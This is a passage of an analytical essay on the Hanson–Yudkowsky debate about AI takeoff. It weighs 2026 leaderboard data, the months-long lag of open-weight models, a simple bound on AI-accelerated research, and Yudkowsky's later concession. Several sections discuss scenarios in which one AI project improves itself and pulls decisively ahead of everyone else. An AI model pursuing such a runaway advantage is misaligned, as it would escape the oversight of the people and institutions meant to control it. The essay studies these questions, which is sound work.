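The competition was even closer by autumn. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Three companies that can each take first place from the others look much more like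 Hanson's industry than like a project far smarter than anything else.

### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify the models. The leading model's abilities stay exclusive for no longer than an open-weight model takes to match them.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured this delay for every day from January to late May 2026. For each day's best open-weight model, they found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports for the best score, so the six-month figure looks like the better one.

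Other measurements give similar delays:

| What is compared | Delay |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models with the best models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight models with the best on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models with the best on reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
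| Chinese models with American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), and the furniture figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The delays are longer on these specialised tests than on the general index. Edwards and Emberson mention that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones.

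The most recent figures are from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used a different index and counted the days between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On release it had matched a Claude model that was 64 days old, and a month later it was 93 days behind. Delays at release were mostly two to six months. Raschka put DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, which was the time since OpenAI had released its first reasoning models.

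According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 was American. This is compatible with Hanson's view, since he thought a leading nation might dominate as Britain once did. It is also possible that if an American company pulled away, it and its closest rivals would all be under one government able to take control of them.

Hanson predicted the spread better than Yudkowsky did, but a delay of several months is short only at today's pace. If the leader's progress became ten times faster and its followers' did not, the leader would advance as far in four months as it now does in more than three years. Whether the followers are close enough therefore depends on whether AI is starting to speed up its own development.

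### Has the research loop started?

Shulman's feedback loop, which could run on designed AI as well as on ems, needs AI to do most of the work. Suppose AI does some fraction *f* of the research instantly and people still have to do the rest, with neither able to replace the other. Research then speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does a quarter of the work, research is at most a third faster. The limit rises to twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when it does 90 percent. Most of the speedup comes as AI takes over the last part of the work, so a company could hand over half of its research and still look from outside much like one that had handed over none. These figures ignore that people might choose more ambitious projects once AI did part of the work.

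Epoch tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the work, as Mantell and Stewart report. Epoch studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to the work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The result still matters because the loop requires AI to do all of the research work, including the parts that are hard to check automatically.

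Epoch finds that the best scores on the index have risen in a straight line since September 2024. If the loop were running strongly, they should be rising faster and faster. This doesn't rule out a weak loop, because nobody knows whether a point gained at the top of the scale takes the same effort as one lower down. Researchers may be getting more productive while the remaining problems get harder. Companies have also been adding chips, which would raise scores without any help from AI researchers.

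Progress sped up once, with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch puts their rate of improvement at 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Reasoning plausibly qualifies, and Yudkowsky's supporters can reasonably count it among the insights he said were missing. But OpenAI's lead lasted only a few months before a Chinese company released a comparable model for anyone to download, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario needs a large innovation to stay local.

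### What released models can't show

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Edwards and Emberson warn that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI let only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no index score.

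Suppose every leading company keeps each new model to itself for three months before releasing it. The public data would still show the gaps between those companies correctly, but would understate their lead over everyone else by three months. If only one company held models back, the data would not show even its lead over its closest rivals. A project that was starting to pull away would have an obvious reason to do this, since Shulman's leader gains most by using its AI for research before selling it.

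More fundamentally, the record since 2012 can't settle Yudkowsky's main prediction, which concerns what happens after an AI becomes good enough to improve itself substantially. Companies could stay within months of one another until then, and one of them could still pull away. The record does undermine his argument from incompatible architectures, which he explicitly based on what AI projects looked like in 2008. It bears much less on Shulman's argument, which assumes only a modest lead and a lot of hardware, both of which already exist, and a cheap researcher to run on that hardware.

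### Yudkowsky's concession

In September 2021, in written comments to the investor Jaan Tallinn about his discussions with Ngo, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised during the 2010s "much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". He did not see this as a reason to move towards Hanson's position. He thought he had defended only the part of his own position he was surest of, and that events could turn out more extreme.

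Yudkowsky separated two claims that he thought people might confuse. The first was that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself to superintelligence. He was nearly certain of this, but unsure how far below that level the process could begin. The second was that AI might improve a great deal before self-improvement began, because developers gave it more computing and longer training. Tallinn had compared the danger to falling into a pit, and Yudkowsky called this period of easy scaling a slide, which might or might not carry an AI over the edge. He added that methods that scale easily are likely to produce interesting results first, and so are more likely to reach the edge.

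Yudkowsky put it more combatively in his remarks to Ngo about GPT-3, saying that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between him and Hanson. He recalled arguing in the debate that humans have no special brain region for designing cars and yet design them, so a general architecture should generalise. 1a3orn searched the book of the debate for the words "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find that argument. The book does contain a related claim, that an AI able to do something like biology research could also learn many other jobs, but that claim doesn't cover how simple such an AI would be.

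Yudkowsky has a good case on generality. One fairly simple method has produced systems that write programs, translate and answer legal questions, sooner than either man expected. But he treats several disagreements as one, and he was wrong to expect that improvements would stay inside the project that made them and that hardware would matter little. Those mistakes bear more directly on locality than generality does. Any rival with enough money can use a method that improves when developers add more chips, and so far several have.
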